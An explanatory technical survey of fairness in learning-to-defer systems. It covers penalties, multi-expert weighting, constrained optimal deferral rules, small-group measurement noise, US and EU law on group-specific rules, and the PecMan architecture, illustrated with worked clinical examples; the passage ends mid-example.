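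To keep the penalty smooth, Madras and colleagues compute the rates from probabilities instead of counting wrong diagnoses. If the system gives a sick patient a 0.7 probability of having the disease, that patient counts as 0.3 of a missed case.

### Group cut-offs and learned rules

The simpler form of the method starts with a finished model and sets two cut-offs, and the system defers when a score falls between them. To reduce the gap, developers can choose a separate pair for each group. For example, the system might defer scores between 0.2 and 0.8 in group A and between 0.4 and 0.7 in group B. A patient in group A with a score of 0.3 would then see a clinician, while the model would report no disease for a patient in group B with the same score.

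Two groups need only four cut-offs, so Madras and colleagues used random search. They tried 1,000 combinations, chose the one with the lowest loss on half of the test data, and evaluated it on the other half. Gradient-based methods were slower and did worse, apparently because they got stuck in shallow local minima.

The other form is a learned rule, in which a neural network computes a probability of deferral from the patient's features and the model's score. The system defers if this probability is above 0.5. During training, a random draw with that probability decides whether to defer each case, and a smooth approximation of the draw lets gradient descent adjust the network. Madras and colleagues add that it can help to prevent the deferral network's training from changing the model, so that the model still predicts well by itself.

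### Experiments with simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records published by the news organisation ProPublica, and Heritage Health, a dataset of health insurance records. The decision-makers were neural networks with information that the model didn't have.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a defendant reoffends | Whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of serious illnesses, is above zero |
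| Groups compared | Black and non-Black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Accurate decision-maker's error rate | 24% | 16% |
| Decision-maker's extra information | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |

In the COMPAS experiment, the decision-maker's extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently. This partly revealed the outcome being predicted, since anyone who reoffended violently also reoffended. It is like giving a clinician the biopsy result for some patients. It guarantees that the decision-maker has useful information the model lacks, which a real clinician might not have.

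The first decision-maker was accurate but was not trained for fairness. The second was highly biased because the researchers trained it with a negative fairness coefficient, which rewarded unequal error rates. The third was inconsistent and less accurate overall than the model, because the researchers reversed its decisions 30% of the time for younger defendants in COMPAS and for men in the Health data.

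With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a model that abstained without taking the decision-maker into account. The advantage was largest in systems that deferred often and came mostly from smaller gaps between groups. With the biased decision-maker, the COMPAS systems tended to defer less overall and deferred cases from the two race groups at different rates to counteract the bias, adjustments the abstaining models couldn't make.

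For these two comparisons, the researchers plotted only the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness. They selected these settings by their test results, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

With the inconsistent decision-maker, the learned rule deferred fewer of the people for whom the decision-maker was unreliable and more of the others. On COMPAS, the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. But the fairness coefficient was zero in this test, so the ordinary deferral loss produced this result. The subgroups for whom the decision-maker was unreliable also differed from the groups in the fairness comparison, since they depended on age in COMPAS and sex in the Health data.

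Charusaie and Samadi later tested a similar penalty on real people's judgments of 1,000 COMPAS defendants. The penalty targeted demographic parity between white and non-white defendants, and they tried 100 coefficients for it. Their own method, which adjusts the decisions after training, reached smaller gaps than the penalty. The people judged written descriptions of defendants, so the test provides little evidence about clinicians.

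### Why the worst subgroup improved

Madras and colleagues also examined accuracy in the least accurate of four subgroups, formed by race and age in COMPAS and by age and sex in the Health data. The most accurate deferral systems also had the highest accuracy in their least accurate subgroup. They called this a "natural fairness property" of learning to defer and left further study of it for future work.

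The design of the experiment makes this result likely. If the Health decision-maker was originally right for about 84% of both men and women, reversing 30% of its decisions about men leaves it right for about 64% of them, compared with 79% for the model. The system can improve results for women by deferring many of their cases, and protect men by leaving most of theirs to the model. The same choices raise overall accuracy and avoid adding errors in the weaker subgroup. The records also include sex and age, so the rule can easily identify which cases to defer.

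Accuracy could fall in the worst-performing group if the features don't show where the clinician is unreliable. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and the rule can't distinguish the groups. In each group, 80% of cases are easy and the rest are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy cases and 75% of the hard cases right. The clinician gets 90% of the hard cases right in group A but 60% in group B.

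| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Accuracy if the clinician decides the hard cases | 94% | 88% | 93.4% |

A deferral rule trained to minimise system error would defer the hard cases, because group A's gain outweighs group B's loss. A fairness penalty with a large enough coefficient could prevent this. But a rule that can't distinguish the groups would also have to leave some of group A's hard cases to the model, giving up part of that group's gain.

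### Whether the rule needs a new patient's group

Zhang and colleagues write that this method requires each patient's group membership at test time and that theirs doesn't. Their criticism is correct for group-specific cut-offs, since the system has to know which pair of cut-offs to apply, but not for learned rules in general. The penalty uses group labels to calculate the gap during training, but the finished rule needs only the patient's features and the model's score.

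Developers can decide whether the deferral rule's input features include the sensitive attribute. The COMPAS features that Madras and colleagues list include age and sex but not race, so a learned rule could use them without knowing a defendant's race. The Health records include age, which is the sensitive attribute in that dataset. Madras and colleagues say they assume the sensitive attribute is known but don't specify whether they mean during training or in use, which may explain the confusion about whether the rule needs it as an input. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a "Fair L2D" version of the method that is trained with a fairness penalty and takes no demographic information as input.

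A rule that leaves out group membership can defer groups at different rates only to the extent that other features distinguish them. The hospital would still need group labels for some patients to check whether the gap had closed. Leaving the label out also doesn't fully protect privacy, since *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that deferral patterns could reveal demographic information, for example in a system that predicts loan repayment.

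### Choosing among several experts

Madras and colleagues train the system for one decision-maker, though they suggest that the training decisions could come from many people. Pooling decisions from many people hides the differences between those people. For example, one radiologist might be less accurate for women and another for men. A system that chose the more accurate radiologist for each patient could reduce both problems.

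Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a model together with a rule that gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1 for each case. The model counts as one of the experts. For a yes-or-no question, the system's probability of "yes" is:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{1-u}}, \qquad u = \sum_j w_j(x)\, v_j$$

Here $w_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s weight for case $x$, and $v_j$ is that expert's vote (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The model's vote is its probability of "yes". The final answer is "yes" if $u$ is above 0.5. Suppose one expert with a weight of 0.6 votes "yes", another with a weight of 0.3 votes "no", and the model has a weight of 0.2 and a probability of 0.4. Then $u$ is 0.6 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.68, so the answer is "yes", with a probability of about 59%.

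Each training case changes only the weights of the experts who voted "yes", raising them if the true answer is "yes" and lowering them if it is "no". The changes are larger when the weighted sum is further from the right answer. Because the weights depend on a case's features, an expert can gain weight for one kind of case and lose it for another.

When several experts vote on one case, the system is closer to learning to complement than to deferral. To limit the experts' work, Keswani and colleagues' method can draw a small committee at random, with larger weights making an expert more likely to be selected. If the committee has only one member, which can be the model, this is ordinary deferral.

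Keswani and colleagues propose two changes to the loss to make the system fairer. The balanced version adds up the average loss in each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The minimax version minimises the highest group loss, as group DRO does. For two groups, they prove that the gap in loss between the groups is no larger under the best minimax solution than under the best ordinary one. The loss combines missed cases and false alarms, so neither version guarantees equalized odds. Like the penalty in a learned rule, both versions need group labels only for training.

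An artificial dataset had three clusters of points. Two simulated experts were each reliable on a different cluster and guessed on the others, and a simple model could classify the third cluster. Such a model was right 67% of the time when trained alone on all three clusters. The joint system was right every time when it combined the weighted votes, and 91% of the time when it drew a single expert.

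Keswani and colleagues then tested the method on about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of which contained offensive language or hate speech. Another model sorted the posts into two groups, African-American English and other dialects. Of 20 simulated experts, 15 were less accurate on posts in African-American English and 5 were less accurate on the others. For a test with real people, the researchers paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 of the posts, with about ten people labelling each one. The table shows accuracy for each dialect.

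| | Simulated experts: African-American English | Simulated experts: other dialects | Crowdworkers: African-American English | Crowdworkers: other dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Joint system | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced version | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax version | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated experts, the minimax version cut the gap from 10 points to 1 by improving results for the worse-off group. But the simulated experts made their mistakes independently, so a well-chosen group could correct one another unusually well, whereas real people tend to struggle with the same ambiguous posts. The system also relied heavily on the experts, giving the model only about 5% of the total weight. A hospital would gain little from a system that needed several clinicians to read almost every scan.

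With crowdworkers, the joint system improved accuracy for both dialects but reversed the gap between them. The model alone was 4 points less accurate on other dialects than on African-American English, while the joint system was 4 points less accurate on African-American English. The fairness changes didn't narrow the gap, and the balanced version had a gap of 6 points, although standard errors of 2 to 5 points make small differences uncertain. A simple majority vote of everyone who had labelled a post was about 87% accurate, compared with 85% for the joint system.

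One likely reason is that the crowdworkers had no strong shared bias to correct. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on other dialects and 75 on African-American English. Keswani and colleagues also cite the small number of labels per person, which made it hard to learn what each person was good at. Committees needed about 60 people to do as well as the model alone.

A hospital would have similar trouble collecting enough readings. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, note that the version with several experts requires every expert's decision on every training case. Keswani and colleagues allow for missing decisions, but if a hospital already sends clinicians only the cases that are difficult for its model, the clinicians' readings may not show how they would do on the rest. Leitão and colleagues also note that these methods choose the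 best expert for each case without considering how many cases that person can handle. A fair rule could therefore send most of one group's patients to a single radiologist who doesn't have time for them.

### Gaps that reappear on new patients

A small fairness gap in the training data doesn't guarantee a small gap among new patients. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the training and test gaps of models that could not defer. On COMPAS, all the methods they tested had larger gaps on new cases than in training, especially when there were few training cases. Some fairness penalties increased the difference between the two gaps, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training.

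Laakom and colleagues derive upper limits on this difference. For demographic parity, the limit is lower when the groups are closer in size. For equalized odds, it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and true label, so a large dataset can still be too small for this penalty. For example, if 5% of a hospital's 10,000 training patients are in group B and 2% of group B has the disease, the false negative rate in group B depends on ten people. Each missed case raises that rate by 10 percentage points.

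Balancing the training batches, the small sets of cases that a network processes at each step, can help. Laakom and colleagues drew half of each batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS cases, this reduced the gap in positive predictions between men and women in the test data from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one method, but only from 13.6 points to 12.6 for another. For equalized odds, developers would probably need to balance the batches by diagnosis as well as by group. The network would then train repeatedly on the same ten patients, which adds no information about other patients with the disease.

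Charusaie and Samadi prove a different limit for methods that first mark each training case "defer" or "keep" and then learn to predict the mark. They show that, however the cases are marked, two populations can produce the same marks but need different deferral rules. In their proof, the right rule has an error of at most one third in each population, and swapping the rules raises it to two thirds. The marks lose information because a single mark can't record both whether the human was right and whether the model was right. Charusaie and Samadi describe this as a drawback of methods that build constraints into training. Their proof doesn't directly cover the learned rule of Madras and colleagues, which uses both losses in training.

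### Noisy gaps in small groups

The penalty uses the absolute difference between two estimated rates, so chance alone can make it positive. Suppose a system misses 20% of diseased patients in each of two groups. If a sample includes 25 diseased patients from each group, the measured false negative rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. With 400 from each group, the average difference is still about 2 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of group differences exaggerate them for this reason, especially when some groups are small. A penalty could therefore make the system less accurate for one group to close a gap that doesn't exist.

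If a sample contains no diseased patients from a group, that group's false negative rate can't be calculated. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, count how often common measures are undefined in this way and show that small groups' scores can jump when the sample size changes slightly. They propose a test that compares a small group's score with the range of scores a reference group would produce in a sample of the same size. An auditor could use it to check whether a gap is larger than chance would explain before anyone trains a system to remove it.

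Better estimation methods only partly solve the problem of small groups. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) develops such methods and applies them to a model of COVID-19 risk. The methods gave useful estimates for Black patients, even with only 11 false negatives in the data, but the estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too uncertain to be useful. Madras and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by comparing two large groups in each dataset. If a hospital did the same by combining all its non-white patients into one group, the penalty could fall to zero while one of the combined groups still had far more missed diagnoses than the others.

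## The best deferral rule under a fairness constraint

With a fairness penalty, developers choose a coefficient, train the system and find out afterwards how large the gap between groups is. A constraint reverses the order. Developers decide how large a gap they will accept, then look for the most accurate system within that limit. Charusaie and Samadi worked out what the best such system looks like. For equal opportunity between groups A and B, the problem is:

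$$\max \; P(d = y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B| \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is the final diagnosis, $y$ is the true one, $\text{TPR}_g$ is the share of group $g$'s diseased patients whom the system detects, and $\delta$ is the largest gap the developers will accept. The same method can limit the gap in demographic parity or equalized odds, cap the deferral rate, or do several of these at once. It only requires that the model's prediction for a deferred patient not affect the quantity being limited.

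### Why the best rule may need chance

Finding the best deferral rule is computationally hard if the system must treat identical inputs identically. Charusaie and Samadi prove this for a cap on the deferral rate by showing that the task then includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Each item is a kind of patient. Its weight is that kind's share of all patients, and its value is the accuracy gained by deferring those patients.

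Suppose the clinician has time for 50 of every 100 patients, and deferral would help with three kinds.

| Kind of patient | Number per 100 | Extra correct diagnoses if deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 |

Kind 1 offers the largest gain per patient, but deferring it leaves room for only 20 more patients, and kinds 2 and 3 each have more than that. The best plan is to defer kinds 2 and 3, which gains 8 correct diagnoses. Three kinds are few enough to check by hand, but each additional kind doubles the number of combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

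Allowing the system to defer patients at random removes this difficulty. It could defer everyone of kind 1 and a random 80% of kind 2, which fills all 50 places and gains 9.2 correct diagnoses on average. The task is now to choose, for each scan, the probabilities of reporting no disease, reporting disease and deferring, which must add up to one. Accuracy and the gap between groups are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

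### Three scores and a multiplier

The solution builds on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma gives the test that detects a real effect most often while keeping false alarms below a set rate. This test takes the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses and applies a cut-off to it. Charusaie and Samadi extend the lemma to more than two options and to limits other than the false-alarm rate.

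In their version, each option gets a score, which is its chance of being correct minus a multiplier $k$ times its contribution to the gap. The system takes the option with the highest score. For equal opportunity, the scores for a patient in group $g$ with scan $x$ are:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Report no disease | $P(y=0 \mid x)$ |
| Report disease | $(1+\lambda_g)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$ |
| Defer | $P(m=y \mid x) + \lambda_g\,P(m=1,\,y=1 \mid x)$ |

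As before, $m$ is the clinician's reading, and 1 stands for disease. The adjustment $\lambda_g$ is positive for the group with the lower detection rate and negative for the other group. It raises or lowers an option's score according to the chance that the option detects disease. Reporting no disease never detects disease, so that option's score doesn't change. If both adjustments are zero, the rule is the same as the ideal unconstrained rule.

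Both adjustments come from the same multiplier. If group B has the lower detection rate, they are:

$$\lambda_B = \frac{k}{P(y=1,\,B)}, \qquad \lambda_A = -\frac{k}{P(y=1,\,A)}$$

Each denominator is the share of all patients who are in that group and have the disease. Suppose these shares are 2% for group B and 8% for group A, and $k$ is 0.006. Then $\lambda_B$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_A$ is −0.075. Group B's adjustment is larger because group B has fewer diseased patients, so each extra detection raises its detection rate by more.

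A hypothetical patient in group B has a scan that indicates a 0.48 probability of disease. The clinician reads such scans correctly with probability 0.56, mainly by calling most of them healthy. The probability that the patient has the disease and the clinician detects it is only 0.08. The table shows what would happen to 100 such patients under each option, followed by the scores.

| | Report no disease | Report disease | Defer |
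|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 52 | 48 | 56 |
| Diseased patients detected | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 52 | 4 |
| Score without the constraint | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Score with an adjustment of 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.624 | 0.584 |

Without the constraint, the system defers. With it, the score for reporting disease is 1.3 × 0.48 = 0.624 and the score for deferring is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.584, so the model diagnoses the disease itself. Per 100 such patients, this detects 40 more cases of disease than deferring but makes 8 fewer correct diagnoses overall, a loss of 0.2 per additional detection. The system therefore stops deferring these patients once the adjustment exceeds 0.2.

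The switch also adds 48 false alarms, which equal opportunity does not measure. An equalized odds constraint would add a second multiplier to account for false alarms.

The multiplier is the accuracy lost per unit reduction in the gap. Among 10,000 patients in this example, 200 in group B and 800 in group A have the disease. The hospital could narrow the gap by one percentage point by detecting 2 more patients in group B or 8 fewer in group A. With these adjustments, either change means about 0.6 fewer correct diagnoses, so the most accurate rule under the constraint does some of each, including levelling down (detecting fewer patients in group A). When the system chooses only between reporting disease and reporting no disease, it reports disease at a probability above 43% in group B and above 52% in group A.

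### Finding the multiplier

Charusaie and Samadi first train models to estimate the probabilities in the scores, which requires both clinicians' readings and true diagnoses. Then they use separate validation data to find the smallest multiplier that keeps the gap within the limit. The search is quick for a single limit because the gap moves in only one direction as the multiplier grows. With several limits, they must search combinations of multipliers. If none works, the algorithm reports that the limit is not feasible.

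Sometimes many patients have two options with tied scores, and a tiny change in the multiplier switches all of them from one option to the other. The system then chooses between the tied options at random, with a probability set to meet the limit exactly. Two patients in the same group with identical scans could therefore be handled differently by chance. This should be rare, because scores for real images seldom tie.

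A developer who changes the fairness limit has to repeat the search but not the training. But developers can't make the model fair first and add deferral later, because the deferral rule depends on the model's cut-offs, and the best cut-offs inside a deferral system may differ from the best ones for the model alone.

Charusaie and Samadi also prove that the gap on new patients is unlikely to exceed the limit by much. The possible excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of validation patients, but any error in the estimated probabilities adds to it. A hospital that wants a gap of at most 5 points should therefore aim for less than 5 in validation.

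This guarantee is weaker for small groups. In the gap calculation, each diseased patient in group B gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, compared with 12.5 in group A, so a few unusual patients can change the result. The system also has to estimate how often clinicians detect the disease on particular kinds of scan, and a hospital may have very few diseased patients in group B to learn from.

### Tests on defendants, tweets and incomes

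None of the tests of this method used clinical data. On COMPAS, which includes human judgments of the defendants, Charusaie and Samadi reached smaller racial gaps in positive predictions with this method than with either the fairness penalty or Mozannar and Sontag's system with shifted cut-offs. Their chart shows averages over ten runs and covers accuracies of about 60% to 74% and gaps of about 5 to 35 percentage points. The new method wasn't necessarily more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter.

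The ACSIncome experiment predicted income from 1.6 million rows of US census survey data. The data included no human predictions, so the researchers simulated an expert whose predictions were correct for 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people. They limited the gap in equalized odds, and the system stayed within the limit on test data. Accuracy stayed at about 87%, rising by no more than about one point when they loosened the limit from about 2.5 to 20 points.

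The fairness constraint reduced accuracy only slightly in that experiment, but the system was more accurate overall than the simulated expert was for either group, so most of its accuracy probably came from the model. The constraint might reduce accuracy more in a clinic where the clinician is more accurate than the model.

A third experiment used 24,802 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The researchers limited the gap between tweets in African-American English and other tweets to 10 points for hate speech and 1 point for offensive language. The system met both limits on test data, but the 1-point limit lowered accuracy and made the system's results on offensive language match the humans' own. Charusaie and Samadi conclude that a good strategy is to leave that decision to people when a tweet is in African-American English, and otherwise to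 adjust the model's scores or use a mixture of model and human. This resembles the division of labour by race that Grote and Keeling rejected for patients, although in their example humans made the decisions for the more privileged group.

### Equal system error with simple models

Mozannar and colleagues use a fairness constraint that requires the system's error rate for each group to equal its error rate for everyone outside the group. They restrict the model and the deferral rule to one straight boundary each, partly because simple models need fewer training cases.

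Even without a fairness constraint, the best pair of boundaries is hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a pair with no errors exists. They therefore use a mixed-integer linear programme, which has a yes-or-no variable for whether the system defers each training case and another for whether the model gets it wrong. A solver can find the exact optimum for datasets of moderate size. In one test with 1,000 artificial cases and a simulated expert, the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%. The programme reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

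Developers can add the fairness constraint to the programme as one more equation, but requiring exactly equal error rates can be impractical. For example, if one group has 100 patients and the other has 97, the rates can match only if the system is right about everyone or wrong about everyone.

The programme avoids this problem, perhaps unintentionally. Its variables for the model's errors have a lower limit but no upper one, so the solver can balance the equation by recording errors in the better-off group that the model never made. These invented errors count towards the total the solver minimises, so it reaches the lowest total by making the worse-off group's error rate as small as possible. The constraint as written therefore produces maximin instead of equality. Neither adding nor removing real errors in the better-off group lowers the total, so the solver may leave avoidable errors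 there.

### Matching the cases the model keeps

Deferral can also make a model equally reliable across groups on the cases it keeps. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses deferral to partly resolve the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable diagnoses. The method starts with scores that are calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease in either group. The system then defers patients until the scores of those it keeps have the same distribution in each group.

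Suppose every patient scores either 0.2 or 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 0.2 | 50 | 75 |
| Patients scoring 0.8 | 50 | 25 |
| Deferred | 25 who score 0.8 | 25 who score 0.2 |
| Kept | 50 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.8 | 50 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.8 |
| Diseased patients among the deferred | 20 | 5 |

If the model reports disease at a score of 0.8 and no disease at 0.2, then in both groups 80% of its positive diagnoses and 80% of its negative ones are correct. Among the patients it doesn't defer, it also misses a third of those with the disease and gives false alarms to a ninth of those without it, whichever group they belong to. A confidence threshold couldn't achieve this, because the model is equally confident about everyone. Canetti and colleagues think that matching all four rates without a high deferral rate probably requires deferring some high-confidence cases.

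The clinician receives mostly sick patients from group A and mostly healthy ones from group B. If the clinician misses 20% of diseased patients in each group, the whole system misses 28% in group A and 31% in group B. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that matching the groups on the kept cases does not guarantee anything about the overall process. They suggest that the process might still count as "procedurally fair" if the second decision-maker never errs, but no clinician can guarantee that.

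Experiments on COMPAS scores tested three versions of the method, which deferred only white defendants, only Black defendants, or equal shares of both. In the invented example, the equal-shares version would defer a quarter of each group. A version that deferred only members of group A would defer a third of them.

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) similarly presents abstention as a way to be both fair and accurate, but with fewer cases decided by the system. In a hospital, clinicians have to decide the remaining cases, which takes time, and they may make errors.

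### Forbidding harm to any group

A limit on the gap between groups still allows the system to make one group worse off. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring that no group's accuracy fall. Charusaie and Samadi cite that paper when they warn that a fairness constraint may be impossible to satisfy if developers finalize the model before adding abstention.

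Whether a system harms patients depends on the baseline. In Charusaie and Samadi's example with four types of patient, the model alone detects half of each group, while the best deferral system detects everyone in group A and half of group B. A system that detects half of each group harms nobody compared with the model alone, but it misses half the patients in group A, whom the best deferral system would have detected.

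The condition's effect also depends on whether it protects accuracy or detection. In the example of the patient with a 0.48 probability of disease, the fairness adjustment detects many more sick people in group B but makes more wrong diagnoses overall. A ban on lowering group B's accuracy would block the adjustment unless the group gained accuracy elsewhere, even though the adjustment is meant to help group B's sick patients.

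### Different decisions for identical scans

Suppose a patient in group A has the same scan and the same probabilities as the patient in group B. With group A's adjustment of −0.075, the scores are 0.52 for no disease, 0.444 for disease and 0.554 for deferral. The system sends this patient to the clinician, who calls 88% of such scans healthy, while the model classifies the patient in group B as having the disease.

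Each group has some patients who would do better under the other group's rule. The rules can treat a patient in group A and a patient in group B differently even when both have the same chance of disease. If both of these patients are sick, the system detects the disease in the group B patient and will probably miss it in the group A patient. If both are healthy, the group B patient gets a false alarm and the group A patient probably doesn't. Critics of group-specific rules can argue that the two patients have the same claim to treatment because they have the same chance of disease, and that neither should be made worse off to improve a group average.

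Recorded race is also a rough basis for a decision. Lotfinia and colleagues had to assign each patient at one hospital the race recorded most often across that patient's admissions. A group-specific rule would need a similar convention for patients with conflicting records, and another for those with no recorded race.

People who defend such rules can reply that a shared cut-off already treats groups differently. Lotfinia and colleagues found race gaps in chest X-ray models working alone, and these gaps arose at the shared cut-off, not in the ranking. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the median model gave false alarms on 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. Among X-rays that showed the finding, it detected 50% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% for White patients. The same cut-off was therefore stricter for Hispanic or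 Latino patients.

Changing the training data didn't narrow the gap in false positive rates. The median gap was 9.6 points for models built on race-balanced data, 9.2 for the public models and 9.3 for models built on a network with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, but they didn't test a way to change it.

Their results support group-specific cut-offs less strongly for detection than for false alarms, since no race difference in detection rates was statistically significant across all ages at either hospital. The group that most often had the lowest false positive rate also differed between the hospitals. It was Hispanic or Latino patients at one and Black patients at the other, where the comparison didn't include Hispanic or Latino patients. Cut-offs chosen at one hospital might therefore be wrong at another.

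Much of the dispute depends on why one group scores higher. The scores may be badly calibrated, so that 0.6 means a higher chance of disease in one group than in the other. Group-specific cut-offs would then correct this error and help the system treat equal risks equally. Alternatively, the scores may be accurate and one group may have more disease. In that case, a shared cut-off already treats equal risks equally, and separate cut-offs would treat them differently. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that their tests show neither what causes a difference nor whether the model is unfair. To investigate, a hospital could check how often patients with a given score turn out to have the disease in each group.

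Charusaie and Samadi's formulas separate these two uses of group membership. The probability $P(y=1 \mid x)$ can take the patient's group into account, which corrects poor calibration. The adjustment $\lambda_g$ treats patients in different groups differently even when their probabilities are the same. The objection about identical risks applies only to $\lambda_g$, so a hospital could reject the adjustment and still calibrate the scores separately for each group.

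However, Canetti and colleagues show that even when scores are calibrated in every group, using the same cut-off for every group does not guarantee that positive diagnoses will be equally reliable across groups. Turning a score into a yes or no discards different information in each group, so group membership becomes relevant again.

A system may be able to reduce some gaps without using race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a difference in missed diagnoses between race groups by setting separate cut-offs for different X-ray views. The view is a fact about the image, so few people would object to using it. Other methods use group labels in training but not for new patients.

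### The law on group-specific rules

Section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) forbids American hospitals that receive federal money to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

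In October 2025, a federal court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* struck down parts of the wider rule. The US health department, HHS (2026), described the ruling as covering gender-identity provisions. The other provisions remain in force, according to its Federal Register notice (2026), so Section 92.210 appears to still apply.

The regulation doesn't ban race as an input, and the eCFR text of section 92.210 doesn't specify whether unequal error rates count as discrimination. A hospital could defend a race-specific adjustment as a reasonable effort to reduce discrimination, while a patient could challenge it as discrimination. A system that doesn't use race avoids the extra duties for tools that do, even if its errors are less equal, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

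British law may be less favourable to group-specific rules. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a shared uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, but their argument wouldn't apply to a threshold that depends on race itself.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Developers could rely on this provision to measure gaps and choose a multiplier. The provision less clearly covers a deferral rule that needs every new patient's ethnicity.

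## Group-specific models that need no demographic label at test time

A hospital can use patients' race or sex labels to train a deferral system even if it can't or won't give the system those labels for new patients. PecMan, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, has a separate classifier for each group of patients and a gate that selects among these classifiers and a clinician. The gate's only input is the image. Every test of PecMan used a simulated clinician.

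### Building the system

PecMan's backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of features. Each group has its own head, a small final layer that turns the features into a diagnosis. The gate can select any combination of the heads and the clinician, and the consolidator merges the selected predictions into one.

Developers train the backbone first, on patients from every group. The training uses Fair Identity Scaling, a way of weighting patients that Luo, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *FairVision*, developed for eye disease screening. For a batch of $n$ patients, the loss is:

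$$L_{\text{FIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left[(1-c)\, s^{I}_i + c\, s^{G}_i\right] \ell_i$$

$$s^{I}_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad s^{G}_i = \frac{e^{d_{g(i)}}}{\sum_{g} e^{d_g}}$$

The individual weight $s^I_i$ increases with the patient's loss $\ell_i$. The group weight $s^G_i$ is the same for everyone in the patient's group $g(i)$ and increases with $d_g$, the distance between the losses in that group and those in the whole batch. The setting $c$ balances the two and is 0.5 for the backbone. Luo and colleagues combine the two weights because a few outliers could otherwise raise or lower the weight of an entire group.

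Suppose a batch has three men, each with a loss of 0.2, and one woman with a loss of 1.0. If $d_g$ is the average shift needed to turn group $g$'s losses into those of the whole batch, it is 0.2 for men and 0.6 for women. The group weights are then 0.40 for men and 0.60 for women. The individual weights are 0.19 for each man and 0.43 for the woman, and the combined weights are 0.30 for each man and 0.51 for the woman.

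Only the individual weights favour patients the model gets wrong. If the men had a loss of 1.0 and the woman 0.2, the group weights would still be 0.40 for the men and 0.60 for the woman. With two groups and this distance, the smaller group in a batch is always further from the batch as a whole, so it gets the larger group weight even if the model already does better on it.

In *Fair Distillation*, Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) tested this loss on models working alone. On HAM10000, a public set of skin-lesion images, it raised AUC from 0.889 to 0.917 and narrowed the gap between men and women from 0.013 to 0.007.

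The developers then freeze the backbone and train one head per group on only that group's patients, with $c$ set to 0. The heads therefore differ only in how they weight the same features. *Fair Distillation* builds its heads in the same way, and each head adds about 500 parameters to a backbone of 11 million.

The gate and the consolidator are trained together in the last step, with $c$ set back to 0.5. For each image, the gate assigns every head and the clinician a value between 0 and 1. During training, the consolidator receives each prediction multiplied by its gate value. For a new patient, the system rounds each value to 0 or 1, so a head with a value of 0.42 has some influence during training but none afterwards.

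### A lesion that the clinician misread

Zhang and colleagues show how this works for a woman with a benign skin lesion.

| | Male head | Female head | Simulated clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Malignant | Benign | Malignant |
| Gate value | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| After rounding | Off | On | On |

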